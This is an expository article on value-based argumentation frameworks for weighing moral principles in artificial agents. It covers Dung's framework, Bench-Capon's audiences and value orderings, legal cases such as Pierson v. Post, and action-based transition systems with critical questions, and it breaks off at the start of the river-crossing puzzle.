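# Value-based argumentation frameworks for weighing moral principles in artificial agents

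## Conflicting principles, and how computer science models an argument

Value-based argumentation is a family of formal methods for deciding what to do when there are good reasons for conflicting actions. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law developed its core around 2000 to model court cases in which both sides have a sound argument, and later work applied it to moral choices by software agents. A program using these methods collects the arguments for and against an action and links each one to a social good it promotes, such as life, privacy or property. A ranking of those goods then determines which arguments prevail.

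Ordinary situations call for such a method. Suppose a care program looks after an elderly man at home. He tells it in confidence that he has stopped taking his heart medicine, and his daughter, who arranges his care, asks the program whether he is taking it. The principle of keeping confidences favours silence, but the principle of protecting health favours telling her. Few people would reject either principle, and the program cannot act on both.

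Its designers could rank the principles in advance. If health ranks above confidentiality, the program tells the daughter, and it favors health whenever the two conflict. Legal systems have long used priority rules like this. *Before and after Dung*, a survey of argumentation in AI and law, lists three: prefer the more specific law to the more general, a higher authority's law to a lower one's, and the newer law to the older. Anyone can read such a ranking before the program runs, and similar cases get similar results.

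This drawback also comes up in arguments about how much discretion a judge should have. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley (2005) note in *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument* that applying the letter of the law promotes consistency, but that in some cases the result will seem hard or even unjust on the particular facts. Similarly, a program that always ranks health first would tell the daughter even about a missed cough tablet. Designers can write in exceptions, but only for cases they foresee. The three legal priority rules do not help either, since confidentiality and health are about equally general and neither has higher authority or is more recent.

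A program can instead learn the trade-off from examples. Its designers gather many past decisions, and a training procedure adjusts a numerical weight for each feature of a case until the weighted totals reproduce those decisions as closely as possible. The program might then add 3 because the medicine prevents heart attacks, subtract 2 because the man spoke in confidence, and add 0.5 because the daughter arranges his care. The total of 1.5 is above zero, so the program tells her. For the cough tablet, the 3 might shrink to 0.2, which would lower the total to −1.3, and the program would not tell her. Unlike a bare ranking, such a score reflects how much is at stake.

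But the man may ask why the program broke his confidence, and "1.5" is a poor explanation. A large neural network is even harder to explain, because it may have no single weight that represents confidentiality. According to *Before and after Dung*, courts also have to give reasons with their answers, partly to guide later decisions and partly to persuade the losing side. Some early systems tried to give reasons by presenting a neural network's output as an argument, but the network had already fixed the outcome by other means, so the argument played no part in reaching it. This objection is weaker against a short list of named weights that anyone can inspect. Still, such a list doesn't explain why the weight is 3 and not 1, just as a fixed ranking doesn't explain why health comes first.

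### Rules that hold unless something defeats them

In argument-based methods, the program computes directly with reasons. Unlike a mathematical proof, which stays valid whatever one learns later, most legal and moral reasons are defeasible, meaning that they support a conclusion until some further consideration defeats them.

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), the paper on which most later work rests, opens with an example of two people whose countries are at war, here called Ines and Adam. Ines blames Adam's government for blocking negotiations by not recognising hers. Her accusation relies on a defeasible rule that whoever causes a state of affairs is responsible for it, unless the action was justified. Adam answers that Ines's government does not recognise his either, so by the same rule it is also responsible. Ines replies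 that Adam's government is a terrorist government. If so, her government's refusal was justified and Adam's accusation fails, even though what he said about recognition is still true.

*Reconstructing Popov v. Hayashi in a framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, a formal study of a court decision, distinguishes attacks on an argument's premises, on its conclusion and on the inference between them. For example, a program might reason that a man has stopped his medicine, that stopping it endangers him, and that it should therefore tell his daughter. Someone could deny a premise (he started again yesterday) or argue for the opposite conclusion (he asked for confidence, so the program should not tell her). Someone could also point out that the daughter already knows, in which case the premises may be true but the conclusion no longer follows. A preference for health over confidentiality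 can defend the argument against the objection that he asked for confidence. But as *Before and after Dung* notes, preferences are no defence against an attack on the inference. However highly the program ranks health, telling the daughter what she already knows does nothing for the man's health.

### Dung's framework

Dung's theory ignores the internal structure of arguments and treats each one as an abstract entity whose role depends only on its relations to other arguments. His argumentation framework, written AF = (AR, attacks), has two parts. AR contains all the arguments in play, and attacks records the conflicts between them as ordered pairs, so that (A, B) means that A attacks B. The framework can be drawn as a graph with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. The exchange between Ines and Adam has three arguments, i₁ (her accusation), a (his reply) and i₂ (her remark about terrorism),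 and three attacks, (i₁, a), (a, i₁) and (i₂, a).

The definitions that determine which arguments a reasoner may accept build on one another:

- A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- An argument A is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. In that case S defends A.
- A conflict-free set S is admissible if every member of S is acceptable with respect to S.
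- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- The grounded extension is the least fixed point of the function F, where F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. In a finite framework one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes.

For Ines and Adam the computation takes two rounds. Nothing attacks i₂, so F applied to the empty set gives {i₂}. The only attacker of i₁ is a, and i₂ attacks a, so the next round gives {i₁, i₂}. Adam's argument a is left out because nothing can defend it against i₂. The grounded extension is {i₁, i₂}, which is also the only preferred extension. Dung describes the principle he wanted to capture with an old saying, that whoever has the last word laughs best.

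Every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be empty, and some frameworks have several. Dung illustrates this with a standard puzzle about Richard Nixon, who is presumably a pacifist because he is a Quaker and presumably not one because he is a Republican. The two arguments attack each other, so a set containing both is not conflict-free, but each defends itself and forms a preferred extension alone. The grounded extension is empty because both arguments are attacked, so F adds nothing to the empty set it starts from.

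Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, calls a reasoner credulous if it accepts any argument found in at least one preferred extension, and sceptical if it accepts only those found in all of them. He also proves that a finite framework without self-attacking arguments can have more than one preferred extension only if its graph contains a cycle of even length. The mutual attack over Nixon is the shortest such cycle. A graph without cycles has exactly one preferred extension, which is easy to find by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, deleting the arguments that these attack, and repeating until every argument has been accepted or deleted.

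### The fox on the beach

Legal disputes often contain even cycles. One such dispute, *Pierson v. Post*, shaped this field, and Gordon and Walton, in *Pierson vs. Post Revisited*, call it an important benchmark for computational models of argument. Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds across waste land by a beach. Pierson, who knew of the chase and could see the fox, killed it in front of Post and carried it off. Post sued and won, and Pierson took the case to the Supreme Court of New York, which decided it in 1805.

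*Legal case-based reasoning as practical reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2006) breaks the majority opinion, by Judge Tompkins, into parts. The question was whether pursuit alone gave Post a right to the fox. Tompkins found in older legal authorities that a hunter comes to own a wild animal by taking it, or at least by mortally wounding it. He also argued, as a matter of policy, that if merely seeing, starting or chasing an animal could be the basis for a lawsuit, "it would prove a fertile source of quarrels and litigation." Pierson kept the fox. Judge Livingston dissented because he thought destroying foxes was useful enough for the law to encourage and protect those who hunt them.

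Bench-Capon and colleagues represent *Pierson* and other disputes over wild animals as one Dung framework of twenty-four arguments. Post claims a right to the fox. The argument that he never possessed it attacks this claim, and the argument that he had made an effort that promised success attacks that objection in turn. Tompkins argues from the value of clear law that mere pursuit is not enough, and his argument attacks the argument from effort. Livingston argues from the value of useful activity that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough. Tompkins's and Livingston's arguments attack each other.

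This has the same structure as the Nixon puzzle. One preferred extension contains Tompkins's argument, and Post's claim fails; the other contains Livingston's, and the claim stands. The two judges' arguments alone have an empty grounded extension. In the larger framework, the grounded extension contains some undisputed points, such as that the land was open, but neither judge's argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon write in *Value-based Argumentation* that in a dilemma the grounded extension lets one embrace neither side, while the preferred extensions permit either but give no reason to choose between them. A court must still choose, because one of the parties has to win.

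Dung's method usefully located the point on which the case turned, but that location depends on how someone has drawn the graph. *Before and after Dung* describes the same pair of arguments as a dispute over whether Justinian, the sixth-century Roman emperor whose legal compilation was among the old authorities, still deserved to be followed. In that description, the judges disagree about sources of law, and the conflict between clarity and usefulness is harder to see. The framework does not determine which description is right.

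### Choosing by the purposes of the law

Legal research that did not use graphs had produced a way of choosing before Dung's paper. Don Berman and Carole Hafner presented it in 1993 at a conference on AI and law in Amsterdam, and Bench-Capon retells their argument in *The Missing Link Revisited*. Berman and Hafner compared *Pierson* with two English cases. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, from 1707, Keeble made his living by luring ducks to his own pond and shooting them. His neighbour fired guns out of malice to scare the ducks away, and lost. In *Young v. Hitchens*, from 1844, a fisherman had almost closed a very long net around a shoal when a rival slipped through the gap and took the fish, and the rival won.

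Berman and Hafner asked how one might argue for the rival in *Young* with only the two earlier cases to go on. His lawyer cites *Pierson* to argue that there is no right without capture. Young's lawyer answers that Post hunted for pleasure while Young was earning his living, and that Keeble won without having caught his ducks. The rival's lawyer replies that Keeble owned the pond, whereas nobody owned the open water, and that the rival acted from competition, not malice. Comparing the facts doesn't settle which resemblance should count. Bench-Capon checked this impasse with a stricter method, due to Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, in which each decided case yields two competing rules and a priority between them. He could add a priority either for or against Young without contradicting the earlier cases.

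To solve this problem, Berman and Hafner looked at why the judges had decided as they did. In *Pierson* the reason was certainty. In *Keeble* it was the benefit of supplying the nation's markets, and the fact that a man could live by catching ducks suggested that people would pay for them. In *Young* the same fish reach the same markets whichever man lands them, so economic benefit favours neither side. Certainty can then decide the case, as it did in *Pierson*, and the rival wins. *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) later took up the challenge of modelling cases by the values at stake as well as by their factual similarities and differences.

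*Young* is a simpler case because one purpose drops out and only the other remains. *Pierson* is harder because certainty favours Pierson, the destruction of foxes favours Post, and a legal system might well have both purposes. A judge who has identified the purposes therefore still has to rank them. Bench-Capon calls such a decision rational only in the sense that someone can give reasons for it, and he allows that the weight of a social purpose may change over time and between jurisdictions.

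### Audiences, and why action differs from fact

If rankings vary, it matters whose ranking we use. Here the field drew on Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher with a background in law who wrote *The New Rhetoric* with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. Perelman held that whether an argument is acceptable depends on its audience, as well as on the argument and its rivals. People may disagree about a decision because they differ over which rule applies, which ends to consider, or how to interpret a value, even if no one has made a mistake of logic or calculation.

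*Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) illustrates this with income tax. Higher rates reduce inequality and lower rates encourage enterprise. Two people can agree on both effects and still vote differently because one cares more about equality and the other about enterprise. Politicians choose their arguments to suit what their audience values. When Margaret Thatcher's government cut taxes on high earners in the 1980s, it told party conferences that people deserved to keep more of their earnings. It told most voters, who did not pay the higher rates, that the benefits would trickle down to everyone.

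Perelman describes the disagreement, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson use the American philosopher John Searle's notion of direction of fit to explain why it can be rational. A belief about the present or the past has to fit the world. Since there is only one actual world, a question of fact has a right answer, and people with complete information ought to be able to agree on it. Letting one's wishes influence such a belief is wishful thinking. When people decide what to do, they are instead trying to make the world fit what they want. Many futures are possible, and people who agree on all the relevant facts may want different ones.

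In the example, Trevor and Katie are choosing how to travel to a conference in Paris. Trevor argues for the plane because it is quickest, and Katie for the train because it is more pleasant. Neither can deny the other's argument, but neither has to give way, because Trevor may prefer speed and Katie comfort. A rail strike would defeat the argument for the train however much Katie likes trains, because preferences can only decide between options that the facts allow.

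Judges both fit new cases to past decisions and, where those decisions leave the matter open, choose what the law will be. This may help explain why judges on the highest courts still disagree, even with the same training and the same case file. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's overview reports that almost a fifth of the cases before the US Supreme Court between 2000 and 2018 were decided five to four.

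It is less clear how far the analogy applies to ethics. A taste for trains needs no defence, but someone who thinks the care program should keep the old man's secret will usually believe that other people should think so too, and many philosophers hold that moral questions have right answers. Searle's point leaves open whether they do, but it does establish that a person can reject a moral conclusion without having missed a fact or made a faulty inference. A program that treated every such disagreement as an error would therefore misdescribe many of them.

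Dung's framework can easily accommodate the difference between facts and actions by requiring sceptical acceptance of factual arguments and only credulous acceptance of arguments about what to do. Trevor may then take the plane and Katie the train. Bench-Capon and Atkinson find this insufficient because it shows that a choice exists but gives no motive for it, and past choices don't help predict the next one. Their alternative is the value-based argumentation framework, which attaches a value to each argument and uses each audience's ordering of the values to determine which attacks succeed.

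## How an ordering of values decides which attacks succeed

In Dung's framework, every attack succeeds. If the care program accepts the argument for keeping the old man's secret, it has to give up every argument that this one attacks, however important. Bench-Capon drops that assumption and keeps nearly everything else. He distinguishes an attack, an objection that anyone can recognise, from a defeat, an attack that succeeds with a particular audience. Someone who cares more about health than about confidentiality can agree that the man's wish for secrecy counts against telling his daughter, and still tell her.

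### The five parts

A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) is a structure VAF = (AR, attacks, V, val, P), where:

- AR is a finite set of arguments.
- attacks is a set of ordered pairs of arguments, as in Dung's framework, except that no argument may attack itself.
- V is a non-empty set of values.
- val is a function that gives each argument one value from V, which accepting the argument promotes or defends.
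- P is the set of audiences, each of which stands for an ordering of V.

In the care example, AR contains t (tell the daughter) and k (keep the secret), and each attacks the other. V contains health and confidentiality, val(t) is health, and val(k) is confidentiality. Two values allow two complete orderings, three allow six, and ten allow more than three million. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that P need not contain all of them and may hold only the orderings of the people involved, or only those that meet some condition. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* introduced the idea in 2002 with a single ordering in place of P. With a set of audiences, one can compare what different people would accept in the same dispute.

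To work out what an audience a accepts, we replace P with that audience's preferences, which gives AVAF = (AR, attacks, V, val, Valpref_a). Valpref_a is a set of ordered pairs of values (v, w), each meaning that a prefers v to w. The preferences must be transitive, so an audience that prefers life to liberty and liberty to property also prefers life to property. They must also be asymmetric, so no audience can prefer both life to property and property to life.

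Argument A defeats argument B for audience a if and only if A attacks B and a does not prefer val(B) to val(A).

Because of the negative wording, an attack fails only if the audience prefers the target's value to the attacker's. It succeeds if the attacker's value ranks higher, if both arguments have the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values. If the designers of the care program never rank health against confidentiality, t and k defeat each other, and the program cannot decide between them, just as Dung's reasoner could not decide about Nixon. If they put health first, k's attack on t fails, t's attack on k succeeds, and the program tells the daughter.

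A VAF with only one value behaves exactly like a Dung framework. If every argument has its own value, ranking the values is the same as ranking the arguments, as in preference-based argumentation frameworks. Dung's other definitions still apply with "defeats" in place of "attacks", so a set is conflict-free for an audience if no member defeats another.

### Truth comes first

The function val must give every argument a value, including statements of fact, which promote no social good. Bench-Capon gave these the value "fact" in 2003, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon call it "truth". Every audience must rank this value above all others, so an attack by a factual argument always succeeds.

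During a rail strike, the argument "No trains are running" has the value truth. It attacks Katie's argument for taking the train, which has the value comfort. If she were allowed to rank comfort above truth, the attack would fail and she could still choose the train.

Facts can be in dispute, however. Suppose the old man says he started his tablets again this morning, but the pill box still holds today's dose. The two factual arguments attack each other, and because both have the value truth, no ranking of values can decide between them. Bench-Capon advises settling such questions before arguing about values. If they can't be settled, a person being persuaded may resolve the doubt in whichever way suits him, so a persuasive case has to work either way.

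The label also has no degrees, so "He has probably started again" defeats the argument for telling the daughter just as a reliable pill count would, unless another factual argument attacks it. If a small chance of serious harm is reason enough to act, the designers have to add that as a separate argument.

### The procedure

Bench-Capon's procedure for one audience puts a new step in front of the usual method for graphs without cycles:

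1. Delete every attack whose target has a value that the audience prefers to the attacker's.
2. Accept what nothing now attacks, remove what it defeats, and repeat until a round accepts nothing new.

Frolov (2022), in *On the Bench-Capon Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, applies the framework to a dispute about vaccination. One speaker urges another to get vaccinated so that the population reaches herd immunity and the restrictions can end. The other answers that no vaccine is perfectly safe, and that if everyone else gets vaccinated, he can have the benefit without the risk. In Dung's framework, their eleven arguments have two preferred extensions, one containing all of the first speaker's arguments and the other all of the second's. Frolov assigns the value of public safety to the first speaker's arguments and personal safety to the second's. An audience that ranks public safety higher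 then accepts exactly the first speaker's arguments, and an audience with the opposite ordering accepts exactly the second's.

The ordering of values almost entirely decides the outcome here. Every attack runs from one speaker to the other, so for an audience that prefers public safety, step 1 deletes every attack on the first speaker's arguments, and all of them stand regardless of how good his replies were. The outcome also depends on which value each argument serves, which Frolov lists by hand. He says he is leaving aside how anyone could verify that an argument serves the value given to it.

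The pattern of attacks matters more when arguments with the same value attack each other. Take three arguments in a ring, where a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. Arguments a and b have the value V1, and c has the value V2. In Dung's framework, the only preferred extension is the empty set. If we accept a, we have to reject b, so no accepted argument attacks c, which attacks a. The same thing happens if we start with b or c.

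If the audience puts V2 first, b's attack on c fails because c has the preferred value. Nothing else attacks c, so the audience accepts c, which defeats a. Since a was b's only attacker, the audience also accepts b, and the result is {b, c}. If the audience puts V1 first, c's attack on a fails instead. The audience accepts a, which defeats b. Since b was c's only attacker, the audience also accepts c, and the result is {a, c}.

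Both audiences accept c, one because it ranks c's value above its attacker's and the other because a defeats that attacker. Bench-Capon proved in the 2002 paper that in any such ring with two values, the argument whose value differs from the other two is accepted under either ordering. He calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience accepts it.

Adding values can also change which arguments Dung's framework accepts. Suppose x attacks y and y attacks z, where y and z share one value and x has another. Without values, the accepted set is {x, z}. But an audience that prefers the value of y and z disregards x's attack, accepts y and so has to reject z, even though z has the value this audience prefers.

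### Why each audience gets one answer

In these examples, each audience ended up with exactly one set of arguments. Bench-Capon proves that this always happens if no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. The theorem implicitly assumes that the audience ranks all the values in a cycle against one another. Without such a ranking, t and k in the care example defeat each other, and {t} and {k} are both preferred extensions.

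The first half of the proof shows that step 1 breaks every cycle. Any cycle contains at least two values, and one of them, v, ranks lowest for the audience. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with value v must attack an argument with a different value, because otherwise every argument in the cycle would have value v. The audience prefers that other value to v, so the attack fails and step 1 deletes it. Deleting attacks cannot create new cycles, so the remaining graph has none.

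The second half shows that if the graph is finite and has no cycles, the audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty. A walk that starts at any argument and keeps moving to an attacker can never return to an argument it has visited, so it must stop at an argument u that nothing attacks. No extension can contain an argument that u defeats, because nothing can defend it against u, so u can join any extension without conflict. A preferred extension is already as large as possible, so it must contain u and exclude whatever u defeats. The same reasoning then applies to any argument whose attackers have all been excluded, because the extension defends it. Each round settles at least one argument, until every argument is either in or out. The resulting extension is also the grounded extension, because the procedure builds it up from the arguments that nothing attacks.

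The computation is also fast. Step 1 examines each attack once, and step 2 takes time proportional to the number of attacks. This is well within polynomial time, the usual standard for a calculation to stay manageable as the problem grows. In Dung frameworks with cycles, by contrast, deciding whether any preferred extension contains a given argument is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems in polynomial time in the worst case.

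The theorem doesn't cover cycles of arguments that all promote the same value, and Bench-Capon thinks such cycles should not occur. He compares odd-length cycles of this kind to paradoxes and even-length ones to dilemmas, and regards either as a sure sign of faulty reasoning. This seems too strict. Disputed facts produce such cycles, as he allows, and so do two ways of pursuing the same good. The care program may have a health reason to tell the daughter and a health reason to keep quiet, since the man might stop reporting his symptoms if it told her. Both arguments are sensible, but a ranking of values can't choose between them, because the question is which action serves health better.

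### Accepting an argument together with its attacker

In the ring of three arguments, {b, c} is an extension although b attacks c, and {a, c} is an extension although c attacks a. The definition allows this because it forbids only defeats within an extension. Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, object that an extension is supposed to represent a coherent position, and that it is hard to call a set coherent if it includes an argument and an unanswered objection to it. Amgoud, in *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, had already argued that the three main ways of extending Dung's theory, in all of which an attack fails if its target is stronger than the attacker, can lead to unintended results.

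The problem arises only with one-way attacks. If two arguments attack each other and the audience prefers one of their values, the argument with that value defeats the other, so they can't both be accepted. When a weaker argument attacks a stronger one, Amgoud and Vesic repair the attack by reversing it, so that the stronger argument defeats the weaker. Their later paper, *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks*, describes this repair as one of two distinct roles that preferences play.

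Atkinson and Bench-Capon model a debate in which a government wants to reduce road deaths and can either install speed cameras or educate drivers. The arguments for both measures promote the value of life. One objection is that cameras intrude on privacy, and another is that education costs too much. The government ranks budget first, then life, then privacy, and compliance with speed limits last. The cost objection defeats the argument for education because budget ranks above life. The privacy objection fails to defeat the argument for cameras because life ranks above privacy. Nothing attacks the privacy objection, so the preferred extension contains both it and the argument for cameras. If the failed attack were reversed, the argument for cameras would defeat the privacy objection and exclude it from the extension.

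Atkinson and Bench-Capon mark the privacy objection as "ineffective". It stays on record because nobody has answered it, but the government doesn't act on it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon criticize reversing the attack because doing so erases the difference between an argument that has failed and one that people should acknowledge but not follow.

Their example gives a further reason to side with them. The debate also includes the argument that cameras would make more drivers obey the speed limit. The government ranks privacy above compliance, so the privacy objection defeats this argument. If attacks reverse, the argument from life defeats the privacy objection, which then no longer defeats the argument from compliance. The government would then have to accept compliance as a good reason for cameras, although it cares more about privacy.

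The record of overridden objections can also help to break ties. If the government had plenty of money and ranked life above budget, the arguments for cameras and for education would both survive, each attacking the other with the same value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would lean towards education because it overrides no privacy objection. But it does override a cost objection, unless the extra money has removed that objection. Breaking the tie therefore requires a preference between privacy and budget. The government's ordering may well contain one, but the definition of a preferred extension doesn't use it to break ties.

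Keeping the objection means that a preferred extension can contain both an argument for installing cameras and an argument against it. A program that acted on every accepted argument would then receive contradictory instructions. To prevent this, someone has to check after the calculation which accepted arguments attack other accepted ones, because the framework's five parts do not include the label "ineffective".

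Modgil and Prakken (2011), in *Revisiting Preferences and Argumentation*, propose another solution, in which attacks determine which arguments can belong to the same extension and defeats determine only whether an argument is acceptable. The privacy objection and the argument for cameras then cannot share an extension. In a bare VAF, however, the uniqueness result would no longer hold. Neither argument has a defeater left, so each could belong to an extension without the other, and the government would again have two answers. Modgil and Prakken designed their rule for ASPIC+, which builds each argument from premises and inference rules and so has information that a bare graph lacks.

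### What a single node can hide

Prakken (2013), in *Relating ways to instantiate abstract argumentation frameworks*, argues that this missing information matters. In his example, a patient is injured during an appendicitis operation and claims compensation. The doctor is liable if negligence caused the injury, and an injury in an operation that isn't risky counts as negligence. Appendicitis operations are generally not risky, but operations on people with bad circulation are. One medical test indicates that the patient has bad circulation, and another indicates that he doesn't.

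Prakken counts ten arguments in this exchange because every step in the reasoning is an argument in its own right. The three easiest to see are the patient's claim, the doctor's reply that the operation was risky, and the patient's answer from the second test. Prakken also counts seven attacks, but only four are independent. The other three repeat them, because an objection to an early step is also an objection to every later step that rests on it. Someone who looks only at the graph sees seven conflicts and may resolve some of them inconsistently.

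A VAF can produce this kind of mismatch because it gives one value to a whole argument. Suppose the care program reasons that it should tell the daughter, for the sake of the man's health, and that once she knows, she should come every evening to watch him take his tablets, for the sake of his safety. The second argument rests on the first, so the man's request for confidence attacks both. For an audience that ranks safety first, confidentiality second and health third, the request defeats the first argument but not the second. The program concludes that the daughter should come and watch him take his tablets, but that it must not tell her why.

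Including truth as a value prevents some of these errors. In the malpractice case, the dispute about circulation is factual, so the doctor's reply would succeed against every later step of the claim, whatever values those steps had. The errors can still occur when a chain of reasoning involves several values other than truth.

One response to the abstractness of value-based frameworks is to give arguments some internal structure. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) attaches a logical formula to each argument and a value to each formula. A dilemma about autonomous vehicles proved too complex for the propositional logic the thesis uses. Prakken and Bench-Capon had already gone further in 2006, rebuilding value-based argumentation with fully structured arguments. Prakken calls the inclusion of values one of Bench-Capon's best ideas, and regrets only that its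 first formal version was so abstract.

Designers who prefer to stay with a VAF can limit each argument to a single step, from one action to one value, so that no argument rests on another. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's template for practical arguments has this form. This limit prevents the mismatch over the evening visits, but the program then can't reason from telling the daughter to what she should do once she knows.

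## How arguments are built from a model of actions and outcomes

In every example so far, someone wrote the arguments by hand, decided which attacked which, and gave each one a value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon automate much of this work. The designers describe the situations that can arise, the actions that lead from one to another, and the values that each change promotes or demotes. A program can then use this description to fill in a template for each argument.

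### A template for arguments about action

The template grew out of the practical syllogism, which goes back to Aristotle. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) starts from a version by the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in which someone has to be in London at 4.15, knows the 2.30 train will get them there by then, and so decides to catch it. A person can accept both premises and still have good reason not to take the train. There may be another way to reach London in time, the journey may prevent something better, or its side effects may be bad enough to make the trip pointless.

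Searle considered a stricter version, in which a person wants the goal "all things considered" and picks the best way to achieve it. Atkinson and colleagues reply that nobody can consider all things. They also use Searle's point that people often find out what they think is best while deciding, so ranking the outcomes beforehand assumes part of the answer.

Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, offered a more modest account. An argument scheme is a template that creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and it comes with a list of critical questions, which are the standard ways to challenge it. In Walton's scheme for action, an agent has a goal G, doing A is sufficient to achieve G, and therefore the agent ought to do A. An opponent can ask whether there are other ways to achieve G, whether A is possible, and whether the agent has other goals or A has other consequences.

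Atkinson and colleagues think the word "goal" covers too many kinds of reasons. Suppose I am in Liverpool, and a friend in London is about to leave for Australia indefinitely. I might say that I am catching the 1.30 train because I want to be in London by 4.30, because I want to see my friend before he goes, or because friendship requires it. Each reason allows different alternatives. If I only want to be in London, I could drive. If I want to see my friend, I could skip London and say goodbye at Heathrow. If I am acting out of friendship, a telephone call and an apology might be enough.

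They therefore divide Walton's goal into a state, a goal and a value. The care program's argument for telling the daughter then has five parts:

- R, the present circumstances: the old man has stopped taking his heart medicine.
- A, the action: the program tells his daughter.
- S, the new circumstances: she knows, she is worried, and he is taking his tablets again at her urging.
- G, the goal: he is taking his tablets again.
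- V, the value: health.

In circumstances R, the program should do action A to reach state S, which realises goal G, which promotes value V. The goal is separate from the state because the state also contains things nobody wanted, such as the daughter's worry. It is separate from the value because people can want the same thing for different reasons. The daughter may want her father to take his tablets for his health, while his insurer may want him to take them because it saves the insurer money.

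The scheme also has a negative form, in which an agent should not do A because doing A would lead to circumstances that demote a value. The argument for keeping the secret takes this form, since telling the daughter would demote confidentiality.

People often leave out some of the five parts. In *Justifying Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney give the example "We should invade Iraq to depose Saddam", which contains an action and its result but no goal or value. An opponent who answers that Saddam has no weapons of mass destruction is guessing at the goal, and may guess wrong. Leaving out the value can help the speaker, because listeners may supply values of their own. A program that chooses by ranking values needs the value to be specified.

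### States, joint actions and marks

To fill in the template automatically, a program needs a formal model of the situation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon took one from Wooldridge and van der Hoek (2005), in *On obligations and normative ability*, who had introduced action-based alternating transition systems (AATS). The original illustration, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon reuse in *States, goals and values* (2016), has an eastbound train E and a westbound train W. They run on separate circular tracks that share one narrow tunnel. An AATS has the following parts:

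- Q is a finite set of states, and q₀ is the initial state. Each train can be away from the tunnel, waiting to enter or inside, so the two trains have nine states.
- Ag is a finite set of agents, here E and W.
- Acᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i. Each train can move or idle.
- J is the set of joint actions, each of which contains one action for every agent. The trains have four, such as (move, idle), in which E moves and W idles.
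- ρ is the precondition function, where ρ(α) is the set of states in which an agent can perform action α. Neither train can move after a crash.
- τ is the transition function, where τ(q, j) is the state that results from joint action j in state q. If both trains are waiting, (move, move) puts both in the tunnel, and they crash.
- Φ is a set of propositions, such as "E is waiting", and the interpretation function π gives the set π(q) of propositions that are true in state q.

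The word "joint" implies no cooperation, only that the agents act at the same time.

*Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) adds a set of values V and a function δ to the transition system, producing an AATS+V. For two states q and q′ and a value v, δ(q, q′, v) is + if going from q to q′ promotes v, − if it demotes v, and = if it does neither. In the train example, moving promotes progress and a crash demotes safety. The function doesn't record how much a transition promotes or demotes a value, a limit that later work on degrees of promotion addresses. It labels transitions because whether a state promotes a value depends on the state before it. As *States, goals and values* points out, reaching a state in which one has $100 promotes wealth only if one had less before.

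In these terms, an argument for agent i consists of:

- the current state q,
- a joint action j that includes i's own action,
- the resulting state q′ = τ(q, j),
- a proposition, the goal, that is true in one of these states and false in the other,
- a value v with δ(q, q′, v) = +.

This supplies the parts of a value-based argumentation framework that Frolov, for example, had to list by hand. Each + on a transition from the current state gives an argument for an action, and each − gives an argument against one. The marked value becomes the argument's value. Arguments for different actions attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same action. An action that promotes two values gets two arguments, so no argument needs more than one value.

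### Seventeen critical questions

Dividing the goal into three parts also multiplied Walton's questions. His question about other ways to achieve G became three, one each for the state, the goal and the value. Atkinson and colleagues also added questions about whether the premises are true, which brought the total to sixteen. Their numbers are in brackets here, with a seventeenth that came with the transition system:

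- **Facts.** Are the circumstances as described (1), and are they possible (12)? Is the action possible (13)?
- **Consequences.** Does the action have the stated consequences (2), and do they include the goal (3)? Are the consequences possible (14), and is the goal (15)?
- **Alternatives.** Could another action achieve the same consequences (5), the same goal (6) or the same value (7)? Does the action rule out another that would promote a different value (11)?
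- **Side effects.** Does the action also demote the value it is supposed to promote (8), demote another value (9) or promote another value (10)?
- **Values.** Does the goal promote the value (4), and is the value legitimate (16)?
- **Choices of others.** Will the other agents do their part (17)?

Question 10 is unusual because it challenges only the reason for an action. Someone who asks it may agree that the program should tell the daughter, but think it should do so for her peace of mind.

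Each question corresponds to a condition that a program can check. Suppose both trains are waiting, and someone argues that E should enter the tunnel while W idles, because this promotes progress. Here q is the state in which both wait, j is (move, idle), q′ is the state with E in the tunnel and W waiting, and v is progress. An objection succeeds under the following conditions:

- Question 2: τ(q, j) is not q′, so the joint action leads somewhere else.
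- Question 4: δ(q, q′, v) is not +, so the change does not promote progress.
- Question 7: another joint action leads from q to a state q″ with δ(q, q″, v) = +, so progress has another route.
- Question 9: δ(q, q′, w) is − for some other value w.
- Question 17: another joint action k contains the same action by agent i, but τ(q, k) differs from τ(q, j).

Question 9 gives no objection here, because nothing goes wrong if W idles. Question 17 does, because E's move is also part of (move, move), which ends in a crash. Question 17 arises only because the model describes joint actions, in which each agent chooses only its own part.

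The formal condition for question 1 is narrower than the question's wording. It holds only if the true initial state differs from q and the agent cannot perform the action in that true state. If the daughter already knows about the tablets but the care program believes she does not, the program has the facts wrong. It can still tell her, however, so the formal condition is not met.

### The farmer's river crossing

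Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the method with an old puzzle. A farmer has to cross a river with a chicken, a bag of seeds and his dog, but his boat can carry only him and one of the three. If he leaves the chicken with the seeds, it will eat them, and if he leaves the dog with the chicken, the dog will eat the chicken.

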